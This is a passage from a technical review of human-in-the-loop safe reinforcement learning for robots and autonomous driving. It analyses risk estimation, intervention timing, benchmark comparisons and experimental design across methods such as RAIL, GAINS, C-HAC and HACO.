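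On five tasks with a real arm, the final policies succeeded in 89.7% of trials, compared with 83.7% for the best competing methods. A person controlled the arm for 0.8% of training steps under UniIntervene++, compared with 54.0% under HIL-SERL. However, people and software together controlled 56% of the steps under UniIntervene++, so the policy still needed a lot of help, nearly all of it from software. On a ring-transfer task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as it learned.

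Ablation experiments on two of the tasks removed one component at a time. Without the program, the success rate fell to zero on both. Replacing the scheduler's learned values with fixed probabilities lowered it from 88% to 75% on one task and from 85% to 80% on the other. Learning when to intervene therefore helped, but much less than the knowledge in the program.

### Which action to execute

An agent can also use a risk estimate to choose its own actions. A distributional critic makes this possible, but the agent becomes risk-averse only if the algorithm gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

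#### H-DSAC: a distribution without caution

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, present Human-Guided Distributional Soft Actor-Critic (H-DSAC), which gives PVP a distributional critic. For each action the critic outputs a Gaussian with mean *Q* and standard deviation σ. At a takeover, training moves these distributions towards PVP's labels of +1 and −1. The policy then maximises

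$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a) - \beta\log\pi(a|s)\big],$$

where the second term is SAC's entropy bonus. The formula does not contain σ, so the policy ignores the spread.

If turning left has a mean value of 0.5 with no spread, and driving forward has a mean of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.5, H-DSAC prefers driving forward because its mean is higher. An agent that used CVaR, here the mean of the worst 10% of values, would turn left, because that mean is 0.5 for the left turn and 0.6 − 1.75 × 0.5 = −0.28 for driving forward. Even that agent would be cautious only about human disapproval, because these values come from takeovers, not from recorded harm.

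The spread σ affects how the critic learns, because training divides each error in the mean by σ². An error of 0.4 produces an update of 1.6 when σ is 0.5 but only 0.4 when σ is 1, so unpredictable outcomes disturb the estimates less. This can make learning steadier without making the agent more careful. The printed gradient for overridden actions uses a target of +1 instead of −1, apparently by mistake.

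In MetaDrive, H-DSAC reached its destination in 83% of test episodes with 0.31 collisions per episode, while PVP reached it in 80% with 0.65 collisions per episode. Li and colleagues also trained a real vehicle on campus roads for 100,000 steps. The driver took over often at first, and again when pedestrians and cyclists appeared at about 50,000 steps. By 80,000 steps the vehicle could complete the route alone. It later drove a second route, but the results are example manoeuvres and don't include a success rate over repeated trials.

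#### C-HAC: when to depart from human guidance

The same group's *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) adds a second stage in which the agent learns from reward. The method, C-HAC, begins with 50,000 steps under human supervision. This first stage appears to be H-DSAC under another name, and its MetaDrive scores match H-DSAC's to the last decimal place, so the two papers do not provide independent evidence for H-DSAC. C-HAC then copies the human-guided policy, keeps the original fixed, and trains the copy on reward for another 950,000 steps without human supervision.

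At each step, a switch decides which policy drives. A separate critic estimates the mean and standard deviation of the return for the action that each policy proposes. With *r* for the reward-trained policy and *g* for the human-guided one, the switch calculates

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{Q_r - Q_g}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_g^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. The reward-trained policy drives only if *P* exceeds 0.85. If both standard deviations are 10, its mean return has to be at least 14.7 higher.

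Li and colleagues call *P* the confidence that the reward-trained policy is better, but strictly it is the probability that one return drawn from *r* beats an independent return drawn from *g*. If returns vary a lot by chance, *P* can stay near 0.5 however much data the critic is trained on, even when it is clear which policy has the higher mean. The early-return rule of Abouelazm and colleagues has almost the same formula, but it is closer to a measure of confidence because it takes its variances from the disagreement among networks, which normally shrinks as data accumulate.

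The switch therefore favours the human-guided policy, which is not necessarily the safer one. Suppose the reward-trained policy always returns 100, while the human-guided policy's returns have a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 10. The human-guided policy is worse on average and much worse in its lowest 10% of returns, which average 72.5. However, *P* is only 0.84, so the human-guided policy still drives.

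Favouring that policy is useful because reward training can quickly degrade a good starting policy. When C-HAC moved to reward training without a switch, its performance dropped by 70% before recovering. A switch that compared only the means reduced the drop to 50%, and the threshold of 0.85 reduced it to 20%. C-HAC had about 200 total collisions in training when the switch compared only the means, and 176 with the 0.85 threshold.

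Of those 176 collisions, about 36 occurred in the supervised stage (0.71 per 1,000 steps) and 140 in the reward stage (0.15 per 1,000 steps). The final agent reached its destination in 91% of test episodes, with 0.16 collisions per episode. These results are clearly better than the 83% and 0.31 after the supervised stage, but the final agent also had 20 times as much experience.

Li and colleagues state a theorem that limits how much worse the combined behaviour can perform than the human-guided policy. The printed proof derives an upper limit on the difference in value and then uses it as a lower limit, so it does not establish the guarantee. The experiments are therefore a better reason to use the switch than the theorem.

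#### RAIL: a score from three warning signs

Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, do not take the risk estimate from a critic. Their driving method, RAIL, combines three cues that engineers can check separately, each scaled from 0 to 1:

- The curvature cue compares the planned path with the path the car is actually following. A large difference suggests a steering fault or tampering.
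- The time-to-collision cue is e^(−*T*/τ), where *T* is the time to collision with the nearest threat and τ sets the time scale.
- The observation-shift cue measures how unusual the 72 lidar readings are compared with clean data.

The printed formula for the curvature cue applies a logistic function to the size of the difference. A standard logistic function gives 0.5 when the difference is zero, but the text describes a value near zero, so the implementation presumably includes a shift.

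With cue values *r*ᵢ and weights *w*ᵢ, the risk score is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{3}(1-w_i r_i).$$

The weights are 0.3 for curvature, 0.4 for time to collision and 0.3 for observation shift. A shield activates when the score exceeds 0.3.

| Curvature | Time to collision | Observation shift | Score | Shield active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.300 | No |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.300 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.400 | Yes |
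| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.314 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.422 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.706 | Yes |

Wasif and colleagues chose this formula so that one strong anomaly could trigger a shield. With their weights, only the time-to-collision cue can do so alone. A complete steering failure on an empty road scores exactly 0.3, which does not exceed the threshold, though a slight reading from another cue would push the score above it. The time-to-collision cue must exceed 0.75 to trigger a shield by itself. If τ is 2 seconds, that requires a collision to be less than 0.58 seconds away. A car closing at 20 metres per second is then within 12 metres of the obstacle, but would need 50 metres to stop at the simulated car's maximum braking of 4 metres per second squared.

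The maximum of 0.706 also means that the score should not be read as a probability of harm, even though its formula comes from probability theory.

#### Blending and choosing shields

RAIL does not simply replace a risky action. If *a* is the policy's action and *ã* the shield's, the car executes

$$u = (1-\alpha_t)\,a + \alpha_t\,\tilde a,$$

where α_t, which is unrelated to the CVaR level, rises with the risk score. For example, if the policy sets the pedal at 0.8, the shield wants full braking at −1 and α_t is 0.6, the car brakes gently at −0.28. Gradual blending avoids sudden jolts, but a mixture of a dangerous action and a safe one can still be dangerous. If the policy would pass an obstacle on the left and a shield would pass it on the right, the average leads straight into it.

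The shields include a steering guard, a brake bias and a speed cap. RAIL chooses among them with a contextual bandit, a simple learner that picks an option based on the current readings and observes how well it works. Each shield has a score that depends linearly on the three cues, and a shield with a higher score is more likely to be chosen. If the scores are 2 for braking, 1 for steering and 0 for the speed cap, RAIL selects them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. A shield earns credit if no person takes over within a set time, minus a small penalty for changing the policy's action by a lot. RAIL thus learns from takeovers which shield suits which danger, but a bad shield also earns credit when a distracted supervisor fails to take over.

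The ablations in MetaDrive show how much each part contributes:

| Version | Success rate | Violations per episode | Average speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RAIL | 0.85 | 0.75 | 22.8 |
| Without time to collision | 0.67 | 1.02 | 22.5 |
| Without curvature | 0.78 | 0.80 | 22.7 |
| Without observation shift | 0.83 | 0.77 | 23.3 |
| Fixed choice of shield | 0.79 | 1.10 | 19.7 |
| Equal weights | 0.81 | 0.79 | 20.4 |
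| Without the shield penalty | 0.74 | 0.72 | 16.6 |

Time to collision is clearly the most important cue, and the bandit also seems worthwhile. Removing observation shift changed the success rate by only 0.02, which is less than full RAIL's standard deviation of 0.07 across seeds. With equal weights, any single cue can reach a score of 0.33 and activate a shield. This fixes the steering failure, but the car drove more slowly and succeeded slightly less often. Without the shield penalty, the car had the fewest violations but drove very slowly and often failed to arrive.

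#### RAIL under attack

Wasif and colleagues also tested RAIL against deliberate interference. In the injection attack, an intruder on the car's internal network biases the steering or the pedals by up to half their range for five seconds in every thirty. In the spoofing attack, false lidar readings create an obstacle four metres ahead, on the same schedule. Each cell below gives the success rate, the share of attacked episodes with a human takeover, and the share of attacked episodes that ended in a collision or off the road. HAIM-DRL is another method that learns from a driver's takeovers.

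| Method | Injection | Spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.23 / 0.85 / 0.62 | 0.49 / 0.21 / 0.23 |
| HACO | 0.58 / 0.90 / 0.75 | 0.74 / 0.24 / 0.29 |
| HAIM-DRL | 0.62 / 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.77 / 0.17 / 0.20 |
| RAIL | 0.68 / 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.80 / 0.03 / 0.11 |

In most columns, RAIL had roughly half the takeovers and crashes of the next best method. Its advantage in success rate was smaller, and a third of the episodes under injection still ended badly. HACO's 58% success rate and 75% crash rate under injection cannot describe the same set of episodes, because a successful episode has no crash and the two rates add up to more than 100%.

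The set-up also favors RAIL. The intruder changes the commands before they reach the safety layer, so a shield can still correct them, whereas an attack on the motors themselves would come after the shield. Two of the cues also measure the steering and the lidar pattern, which are exactly what these attacks disturb, and the other methods had no comparable detector. The tests show that such detectors work against the attacks they were designed to catch, but not how RAIL would handle an attack that resembles ordinary driving.

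### Takeovers at inconsistent times

Methods that learn from takeovers treat the timing of a takeover as information. RLIF, for instance, penalises the agent when each takeover begins. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliable that timing is, using 100 videos of failures in 52 tasks by a robot controlled by π₀, a general-purpose robot policy. Two operators watched every video five times and marked when they would have intervened.

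For both operators, the timing of more than half of the interventions differed by over 10 frames, or a third of a second, between viewings of the same video. One operator's timing was especially variable, with 39% of the differences falling between 20 and 50 frames and 13% exceeding 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds. At ten decisions per second, a shift of a third of a second moves a penalty by three actions, and one of 3.3 seconds moves it by 33.

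Two operators are too few to establish how much people vary in general. Repeated viewing may also have changed their behaviour, since anyone who has already seen the robot drop a cup knows when to expect it. Operators supervising a live robot could be more or less consistent than these two. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that operators take over at the precise moment something goes wrong.

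#### The critic

GAINS assigns +10 for completing the task and −1 for a safety violation or for the step just before a takeover. A robot that repeatedly approaches a spoon in the same way may pick it up and earn +10 if the operator waits, but it earns −1 if the operator loses patience and takes over. A distributional critic can represent both results instead of averaging them.

GAINS uses two critics with 25 quantiles each and builds its training target as follows:

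1. It combines the 50 predicted quantiles for the next state and action.
2. It sorts them and discards the two highest.
3. It discounts the remaining 48, adds the observed reward and trains both critics towards the results.

Discarding the highest values reduces overestimation. For example, if 48 quantiles are 5 and two are wrongly estimated at 30, the mean is 6, and discarding those two lowers it to 5. Zhang and colleagues observed that without this step, overestimation could make a robot return to undesirable states even after repeated corrections.

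They also raised the constant κ in the Huber loss from the usual 1 to 10, the size of the success reward. With κ = 1, an error of 8 produces the same gradient as an error of 1, so the estimate is slow to reflect a rare success. Raising κ to 10 makes the gradient for an error of 8 eight times as large.

This speeds up learning but makes estimates of the tail less accurate. For example, if an action earns 10 in 90% of cases and −1 in the other 10%, its true 0.05 quantile is −1. Training settles at about −0.5 with κ = 1. With κ = 10, it settles at about 2.5, because a nearly quadratic loss pulls every quantile towards the mean. A critic trained this way overestimates the worst returns.

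#### Choosing the candidate with the best lower tail

GAINS trains its policy on the mean of the quantiles, using the lower of the two critics' estimates. When the robot acts, GAINS adds caution by drawing several candidate actions from the policy, averaging the lower quantiles of each one, and executing the candidate with the highest average. These lower quantiles cover the worst 50% of outcomes on two of the simulated tasks and the worst 70% on the other two.

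These are mild settings. The action in the last example earns 8.9 on average, but the mean of its worst 70% of outcomes is 8.4 and the mean of its worst 50% is 7.8. If the alternative always earns 8, the robot takes the gamble at α = 0.7 and the certain 8 at α = 0.5. A smaller α was not always better in practice. When the task was to pick up a cube, the robot learned more slowly with α = 0.1 than with intermediate settings, though it eventually reached a similar success rate. It also learned less efficiently with α = 0.9 than with intermediate settings.

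The candidate actions come from a policy that does not account for tail risk, and the robot can only select the least risky of them. If all of them are dangerous, it still executes one, because the selection rule has no step for requesting help.

#### Simulated and real robots

The four simulated tasks were picking up a cube, opening a cabinet, arranging boxes and straightening a rope. A human operator decided when to intervene, and a trained expert policy supplied the corrective actions, which kept the quality of the corrections steady.

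On the box task, GAINS succeeded in 94% of trials, which Zhang and colleagues report as a 44% improvement over RLIF and a 67% improvement over HIL-SERL. It also did clearly better on the rope task. On the cube and cabinet tasks, AWAC, a method that imitates the more successful recorded actions, did about as well as GAINS and learned faster than the other competing methods. The expert policies for the box and rope tasks were trained with GAINS, so their corrections may have suited GAINS better than they suited the competing methods. All simulated comparisons used three seeds.

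Zhang and colleagues gave RLIF the same success reward as GAINS. Without this reward, RLIF's performance on the cabinet task collapsed after about 3,000 steps because the agent learned mainly to avoid takeovers.

In tests where trained robots were pulled away from an object or had noise added to their movements, GAINS recovered and completed the task in 80% of trials on average, a reported 43% improvement over HIL-SERL.

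GAINS exceeded 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes on two real robot arms, one picking up a spoon and the other inserting a USB plug. It also completed the tasks faster than people did in their demonstrations. The success rates are averages over the last ten training episodes of three runs, and any takeover counted as a failure. The real-world tests measured success and speed but not safety violations, which the researchers did not allow.

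In ablations on the box task, when the robot drew actions directly from the policy instead of comparing lower tails, success fell by 13.4% and violations during training rose by 28 on average. This is good evidence for the selection rule, since only the choice of action changed. Replacing the distributional critic with an ordinary one also clearly lowered success.

Restoring the usual Huber loss cut success by 30.7% but also reduced violations. Zhang and colleagues explain that the agent became conservative because it learned more slowly from success. The sharper tail under κ = 1 may also have contributed by giving the robot a more accurate estimate of its worst outcomes.

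None of these experiments varied how consistent the takeovers were. GAINS may do well because it is robust to poorly timed takeovers, or because truncated targets and cautious choices help with any sparse reward. Comparing well-timed takeovers with deliberately delayed ones would distinguish the two explanations.

### Which experience to replay

An agent that samples uniformly from its replay buffer rarely sees the few transitions that matter most for safety. PVP addresses this by drawing half of every batch from human takeovers. Abouelazm and colleagues object that a separate buffer for expert data can keep old data and bias the agent toward the expert's habits. They store all transitions in one buffer, so the expert's share shrinks as the agent asks for less help.

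RAIL assigns each transition a priority *p*ᵢ that combines its temporal-difference error, its risk score and a mark for a human takeover. Takeovers rank highest, followed by near misses. The probability of drawing a transition is

$$P_i = \frac{p_i^{\nu}}{\sum_j p_j^{\nu}},$$

where a larger exponent ν concentrates training on the highest priorities.

Uneven sampling distorts the critic's estimates unless the algorithm corrects for it. Suppose 50 of the robot's 1,000 crossings by route A ended in disaster. If disasters have ten times the usual priority and ν is 1, they make up 34% of the draws instead of 5%. Without a correction, the critic would estimate the mean cost as 13.8 instead of 2.

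RAIL therefore gives frequently drawn transitions a smaller weight in each update. With a full correction, each disaster counts a tenth as much as an ordinary crossing, and the average update is the same as under uniform sampling. The agent then estimates rare events more steadily but does not become more cautious. With a partial correction, it also becomes more pessimistic, by an amount that depends on the priorities rather than on a chosen risk level.

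RAIL's ablations vary the cues, the weights, the choice of shield and the shield penalty, but never the prioritised replay, so it is unknown how much the priorities help. Giving takeovers the highest priority also makes the timing problem worse. If an operator intervenes three seconds late, the marked transitions may show the car already correcting its mistake, and the agent will replay those transitions more often than the earlier error that caused the danger.

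## How the benefit is measured and what the comparisons show

Wasif and colleagues also compared the complete RAIL with twelve other methods in MetaDrive. Their table covers ordinary, constrained, imitation and human-supervised agents, which few papers compare together. The conclusion depends a good deal on the measure used.

### What a fair test reports

| Measure | Definition | A cheap way to improve it |
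|---|---|---|
| Training violations | Unsafe events while the agent learns, in total and per 1,000 steps | Stop training early |
| Test violations | Unsafe events per episode after training, without an expert's help | Stand still |
| Tail cost | Mean cost of the worst share α of test episodes | Run too few episodes to meet a rare disaster |
| Reward | Return or success rate in the same tests | Take more risks |
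| Environment steps | All experience used, including pre-training | Leave out the expert's own training |
| Human effort | Time spent watching, steps driven and number of takeovers | Count only the steps driven |

In the ablations by Li and colleagues, the HACO agent that learned to stay at its starting point had 0.42 violations per test episode, compared with 0.79 for the full method. A comparison based only on test violations would therefore favor the stationary agent.

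Violation rates can also differ between training and testing. Zhang and colleagues released the benchmark toolkit SafeRL-Kit with their 2022 evaluation of model-free methods. In its task of balancing a pole on a cart, Recovery RL's final policy broke the safety limit in only 0.1% of steps. During training, Recovery RL broke the limit in 16.6% of steps, not far below the 20.0% for an agent with no constraint.

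Many methods also have a setting that trades reward for safety, so one result describes only one setting. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) varied the penalty on predicted risk from 0 to 1 with three seeds. Penalties of about 0.05 to 0.20 balanced reward and cost well, while larger ones such as 0.85 put more weight on reducing cost. Reward and cost did not change steadily with the penalty, because a separate filter also blocked risky actions. We learn little about either method by comparing one's cautious setting with the other's bold one, so a fair test should compare reward at similar levels of cost.

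Simple counts also don't measure severity. In the MetaDrive experiments, each collision with a vehicle or obstacle counts as 1 regardless of speed, even though a car at 40 km/h has 64 times the kinetic energy of the same car at 5 km/h.

### Totals and rates in MetaDrive

The table below uses the figures Wasif and colleagues report and adds a column for the rate per step. HG-DAgger and IWR are imitation methods that learn from a person's corrections.

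| Method | Training violations | Steps | Violations per 1,000 steps | Violations per test episode | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 27,510 | 1,000,000 | 27.5 | 4.12 | 0.67 |
| SAC with a fixed penalty | 2,780 | 1,000,000 | 2.8 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 15,460 | 1,000,000 | 15.5 | 3.28 | 0.52 |
| SAC with a multiplier | 1,980 | 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
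| CPO | 4,360 | 1,000,000 | 4.4 | 1.71 | 0.21 |
| HG-DAgger | 35.58 | 50,000 | 0.7 | 2.63 | 0.04 |
| IWR | 69.74 | 50,000 | 1.4 | 3.61 | 0.61 |
| HACO | 30.05 | 30,000 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| HAIM-DRL | 29.84 | 30,000 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| RAIL | 29.07 | 30,000 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

SAC with a multiplier had about 66 times as many total training violations as HACO, but only twice as many per step. Most of the difference in totals is because SAC trained for 33 times as many steps.

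The total number of violations is still the right measure for someone who has to train one car until it drives acceptably. *HAIM-DRL* (2024) reports that its agent passed a test return of 300 after about 10,000 steps, while the methods without a person needed about 200,000. If each method's violation rate were constant, SAC with a multiplier would have had about 400 violations by the time it reached that return, and HAIM-DRL about 10. Faster learning accounts for a factor of 20 in that 40-fold difference, and the lower violation rate accounts for a factor of 2.

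The average rates are hard to compare, though, because violations probably do not occur at a constant rate. Most of SAC's million steps come after it has learned something about driving, whereas HACO's 30,000 steps all come from early training, when an agent has learned least. If, for example, 300 of SAC's 1,980 violations happened in its first 30,000 steps, its early rate would be 10 per 1,000 steps, ten times HACO's, and its later rate would be 1.7. SAC's early rate could also be low if an untrained car barely moves. Counting both agents' violations over their first 30,000 steps would show how their early rates compare, and a plot of violations against steps would show whether the advantage lasts.

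The violation rates also depend on which steps are counted. If all 30 of HACO's violations happened in the roughly 21,700 steps that the agent drove itself, its rate was about 1.4 per 1,000 steps. HG-DAgger and IWR look safer in the table than they probably were, because 30,000 of their 50,000 steps were recordings of a person's driving. If all their violations happened in the other 20,000 steps, their rates were 1.8 and 3.5 per 1,000 steps, respectively.

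Human supervision in HACO did not clearly make the final policy safer than that of the best constrained agent, SAC with a multiplier. Both had 0.78 violations per test episode, although HACO reached its destination more often. The human driver had 0.03, so even the best trained agents collided about 25 times as often.

The results in CARLA favour human supervision more strongly. HACO and PPO both reached their destination in 35% of test episodes, but HACO had 12 violations and PPO had 81. HACO also needed far fewer training steps, 8,000 compared with 500,000 for PPO. The papers give no standard deviations for these tests, but a nearly sevenfold difference in violations at the same success rate is hard to dismiss.

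### Adding a risk score to human takeovers

HACO and HAIM-DRL learn from takeovers without RAIL's risk score, so they are the natural comparison for judging what the score adds. RAIL had 0.77 fewer training violations than HAIM-DRL and 0.98 fewer than HACO. Each method's total had a standard deviation between 10 and 12.

With five runs of RAIL and three of HAIM-DRL, the difference of 0.77 violations has a standard error of about 7.8. With five runs of each method, researchers could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 20 violations, or two thirds of the total. To detect a true difference of 0.77, they would need about 3,000 runs of each. The result is therefore compatible with a useful reduction in violations, no effect or an increase.

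The test results are just as close. RAIL and HAIM-DRL had the same success rate, and their violations per test episode differed by 0.01. In CARLA, RAIL had more test violations (12.38) than HACO (12.14) and HAIM-DRL (11.25), but it also had a higher success rate (41%, compared with 35% for HACO and 38% for HAIM-DRL). The original HACO paper reports 11.84 violations for HACO in the same simulator. The difference between the two HACO figures, 0.30, is larger than the 0.24 difference between RAIL and HACO.

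The agents also may not have been run under the same conditions. Wasif and colleagues state that all methods used the same observations, seeds and training budget, but every baseline mean in their MetaDrive and CARLA tables matches the *HAIM-DRL* paper to the last printed digit. For SAC with a multiplier, both papers report a standard deviation of 0.79 for the success rate, which is impossible for a value between 0 and 1. The CPO figures appeared earlier still, in the 2022 HACO paper. New runs, some with a person at the wheel, would be unlikely to reproduce all these numbers, so RAIL's tables most likely reuse the old results.

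If so, the comparison mixes different set-ups. The earlier agents had 240 lidar-like distance readings and RAIL had 72. The *HAIM-DRL* experiments used one driver with seven years of experience, while the RAIL paper does not describe its operator or give the number of steps that person drove. RAIL's test violations include lane departures, whereas the earlier papers counted only collisions, so this difference could make RAIL look worse than it is.

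RAIL may also have a larger advantage in smooth driving than its own table suggests. *HAIM-DRL* gives its disturbance rate, the share of steps with abrupt acceleration, as 0.0023 in one table and 0.023 in another. Its text describes a curve that settles near 0.02, which supports the larger number. If that number is correct, RAIL's rate of 0.0027 would be about a ninth of HAIM-DRL's instead of slightly higher. The disturbance rate measures disruption to traffic behind the car, not collisions, but reducing it is still a benefit.

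None of RAIL's ablations removes the whole risk score, so they do not show what the score adds. RAIL's results under simulated attack are better evidence of that, although its cues suited those attacks.

### An outside comparison of constrained methods

SafeRL-Kit gives a more even comparison of methods that have no human supervisor. Zhang and colleagues built five of them on the same algorithm, TD3, and ran each with five seeds on six tasks. They proposed one of the five themselves, the Unrolling Safety Layer (USL), so their results for the other four are more independent. Two of the others are Safety Layer, which corrects unsafe actions, and Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC), which learns a separate multiplier for each state.

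Each cell gives the test return, the percentage of test steps with a violation and the percentage of training steps with a violation.

| Method | Cart-pole balancing | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, no constraint | 238 / 12.9 / 20.0 | 0.80 / 3.8 / 6.2 |
| Safety Layer | 223 / 7.0 / 18.3 | 0.73 / 2.6 / 4.0 |
| Recovery RL | 204 / 0.1 / 16.6 | 0.78 / 2.8 / 5.4 |
| Single multiplier | 232 / 0.03 / 9.1 | 0.74 / 1.9 / 2.3 |
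| FAC | 214 / 0.02 / 2.1 | 0.69 / 0.7 / 1.3 |
| USL | 228 / 0.00 / 1.8 | 0.73 / 0.9 / 1.3 |

There is good evidence that learned cost estimates help. In the driving task, FAC reduced training violations by nearly 80% but also reduced the return by about 14%. Safety constraints do not always reduce the return. In a task where a robot arm pushes a cube past an obstacle, the constrained agents had returns between 0.55 and 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the unconstrained agent.

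Recovery RL performed much worse here than in Thananjeyan and colleagues' tests, possibly because it lacked human expertise. The paper's main text mentions no pre-training on recorded violations, which provided most of Recovery RL's protection in the original experiments. Zhang and colleagues instead blame errors in the risk critic, which better recordings might have reduced.

Tuning can also change how the methods rank. Zhang and colleagues found that the multiplier methods were sensitive to how fast the multiplier changed, and that setting this rate too high could degrade performance dramatically, especially for FAC. A researcher who tunes a new method carefully but runs its rivals with default settings can therefore report a gain that comes mostly from the tuning.

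Violation counts cannot be compared directly across benchmarks. In SafeRL-Kit's driving task, the agent with a single multiplier had about 23 violations per 1,000 training steps, more than ten times the rate of SAC with a multiplier in the MetaDrive table. SafeRL-Kit also counts leaving the road as a violation, and the tasks and algorithms differ in other ways.

All five methods estimate the mean future cost, not the cost of the worst episodes. The benchmark therefore supports predicting cost in general but does not test CVaR. The MetaDrive table does not report tail cost either.

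### The missing experiment

To separate the effects of risk and expertise, researchers would have to train the same learner under four conditions. For RAIL these would be:

1. SAC alone.
2. SAC with RAIL's risk cues and shields, but no person.
3. SAC with human takeovers, but no risk cues or shields.
4. The full method.

Suppose the agent has 10 violations per 1,000 steps with neither addition (condition 1), 6 with risk estimates alone (condition 2) and 1 with a person alone (condition 3). Risk estimates alone then prevent 40% of violations. If the full method (condition 4) has 0.6, they also prevent 40% of the violations that remain when a person supervises. If it has 0.95, they add little, because the person was already preventing most of the same violations. If it has 0.3, each addition makes the other more effective, for instance because warnings let the person react sooner. A study with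 only conditions 3 and 4 would measure the benefit of adding risk estimates to a supervised agent, but not whether they could replace the person.

All four conditions need the same number of steps and the same tuning effort. The same people should supervise conditions 3 and 4, in varying order, so that practice and tiredness do not bias the comparison. Condition 2 would also need a small change to RAIL, which rewards its shields when no person takes over. With nobody present, every shield would appear to succeed, so researchers would have to reward the shields for avoiding collisions instead.

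Researchers already run this kind of test on the parts of a single safety method. USL, for example, has a penalty stage and a correction stage. In a task with a speed limit, the agent with neither stage broke the limit in 62.6% of training steps. The penalty alone reduced this to 2.5%, correction alone to 13.3%, and both together to 0.6%. The penalty alone therefore cut the violation rate by a factor of 25, and correction alone by a factor of almost 5. If the two effects were independent, using both stages would cut the rate by a factor of about 117. The observed factor was 99, so each stage keeps most of its effect when the other is present.

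*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) uses a similar design to test a critic that estimates which states the agent can reach. It compares using the critic in safety training, in choosing actions, in both and in neither. In one task, using the critic only to choose actions led to at most 7 mistakes, compared with 10 for using it in both, but the agent explored less. In a cart-pole task, using the critic only to choose actions did poorly on both safety and exploration. One four-condition study would therefore not be enough, because the value of a combination can depend on the task.

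A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that varies risk estimation and expertise in this way, though several come close:

- In GAINS, Zhang and colleagues compared distributional and ordinary critics, but people intervened in both versions. This corresponds to conditions 3 and 4, and the distributional critic clearly helped.
- Zhang and Guo removed SSkP's risk predictor and kept the demonstrations, again with better results for the combination.
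- Abouelazm and colleagues did the reverse and removed the expert from their driving agent, which had mixed effects.
- *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) has four versions, but a teacher intervenes in all of them. Reward fell slightly and safety became noticeably worse when the teacher's intervention no longer adapted to safety, which supports linking help to risk.
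- *OHP-RL* (2026) removed reinforcement learning and kept the human preferences. On a task of pressing a bell, success fell from 100% to 34%.

*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) describes a method that would suit such a test. It predicts takeovers and penalises the policy for actions likely to cause one. Setting a single weight to zero removes that penalty. But the method also learns a model of the environment, so its results would not apply directly to model-free agents.

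### Who supervises the agent

Researchers can repeat an experiment only as often as people have time to take part, which is why HACO has few runs. Its sessions lasted about an hour, and participants then rested for at least three hours. The results therefore come from fairly fresh supervisors and do not show how well someone would supervise in the sixth hour of a shift. Li and colleagues warn that exhaustion can cause wrong or late feedback.

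Larger studies suggest the benefit does not depend on one gifted driver. *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) tested its method with 40 people and reports that learning was better and faster and that the participants needed no particular expertise. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) compared supervisors who had at least 20 hours of practice in MetaDrive with supervisors who had less than one. Agents learned better from the practised group, but the method still worked with beginners. It also uses a physics-based driving model, which may have made up for some of the beginners' mistakes.

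The way people intervene can change which method performs better. In a task where a robot arm moves a sandbag, *OHP-RL* reports that a rival method, SILRI, became highly unstable when operators only steered the arm away from unsafe areas. OHP-RL worked better with this coarser guidance. A comparison that uses only one style of intervention could therefore unintentionally favour one method.

Simulated experts avoid these problems and make it practical to repeat an experiment dozens of times, but they also make supervision look easier than it is. In EGPO, the method of Peng and colleagues, the expert is a trained policy that checks every action without fatigue. That policy first had to learn to drive, and the algorithm that trained it, PPO with a multiplier, had 15,460 training violations in the MetaDrive table. If EGPO's expert had a similar number, it committed far more violations than it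 later prevented in a single student.

A sensible compromise would be to run the four-condition test with a simulated expert and many seeds, then confirm the main result with people. Researchers could give the simulated expert human faults, such as the variable delays that GAINS measured in its two operators, and check whether the ranking of methods changes as the delays grow.

### From simulators to real machines

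Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* that simulated and real robots will inevitably differ, and that complex real applications would need too much human labour to be practical. They also note that existing methods often overlook mistaken safety signals from people. They propose that robots and people question each other, so that the robot can ask for help when it needs it and the person can find out what the robot has learned. Their position paper includes no experiments, but the studies of late takeovers and long supervision support its concerns.

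Real-robot trials, such as those of PVP4Real and GAINS, provide more evidence about how quickly people can teach a machine than about how much harm supervision prevents. To measure the harm prevented, researchers would have to let an unsupervised robot crash for comparison, which would be expensive or dangerous.

The simulator results give some idea of how far these methods are from use in real cars. HACO's 30 violations happened in about 50 minutes of supervised driving, or roughly one collision every 100 seconds. A person in a real car would probably intervene earlier than one at a simulator, which should reduce collisions but also leave the agent with less of its own driving to learn from.
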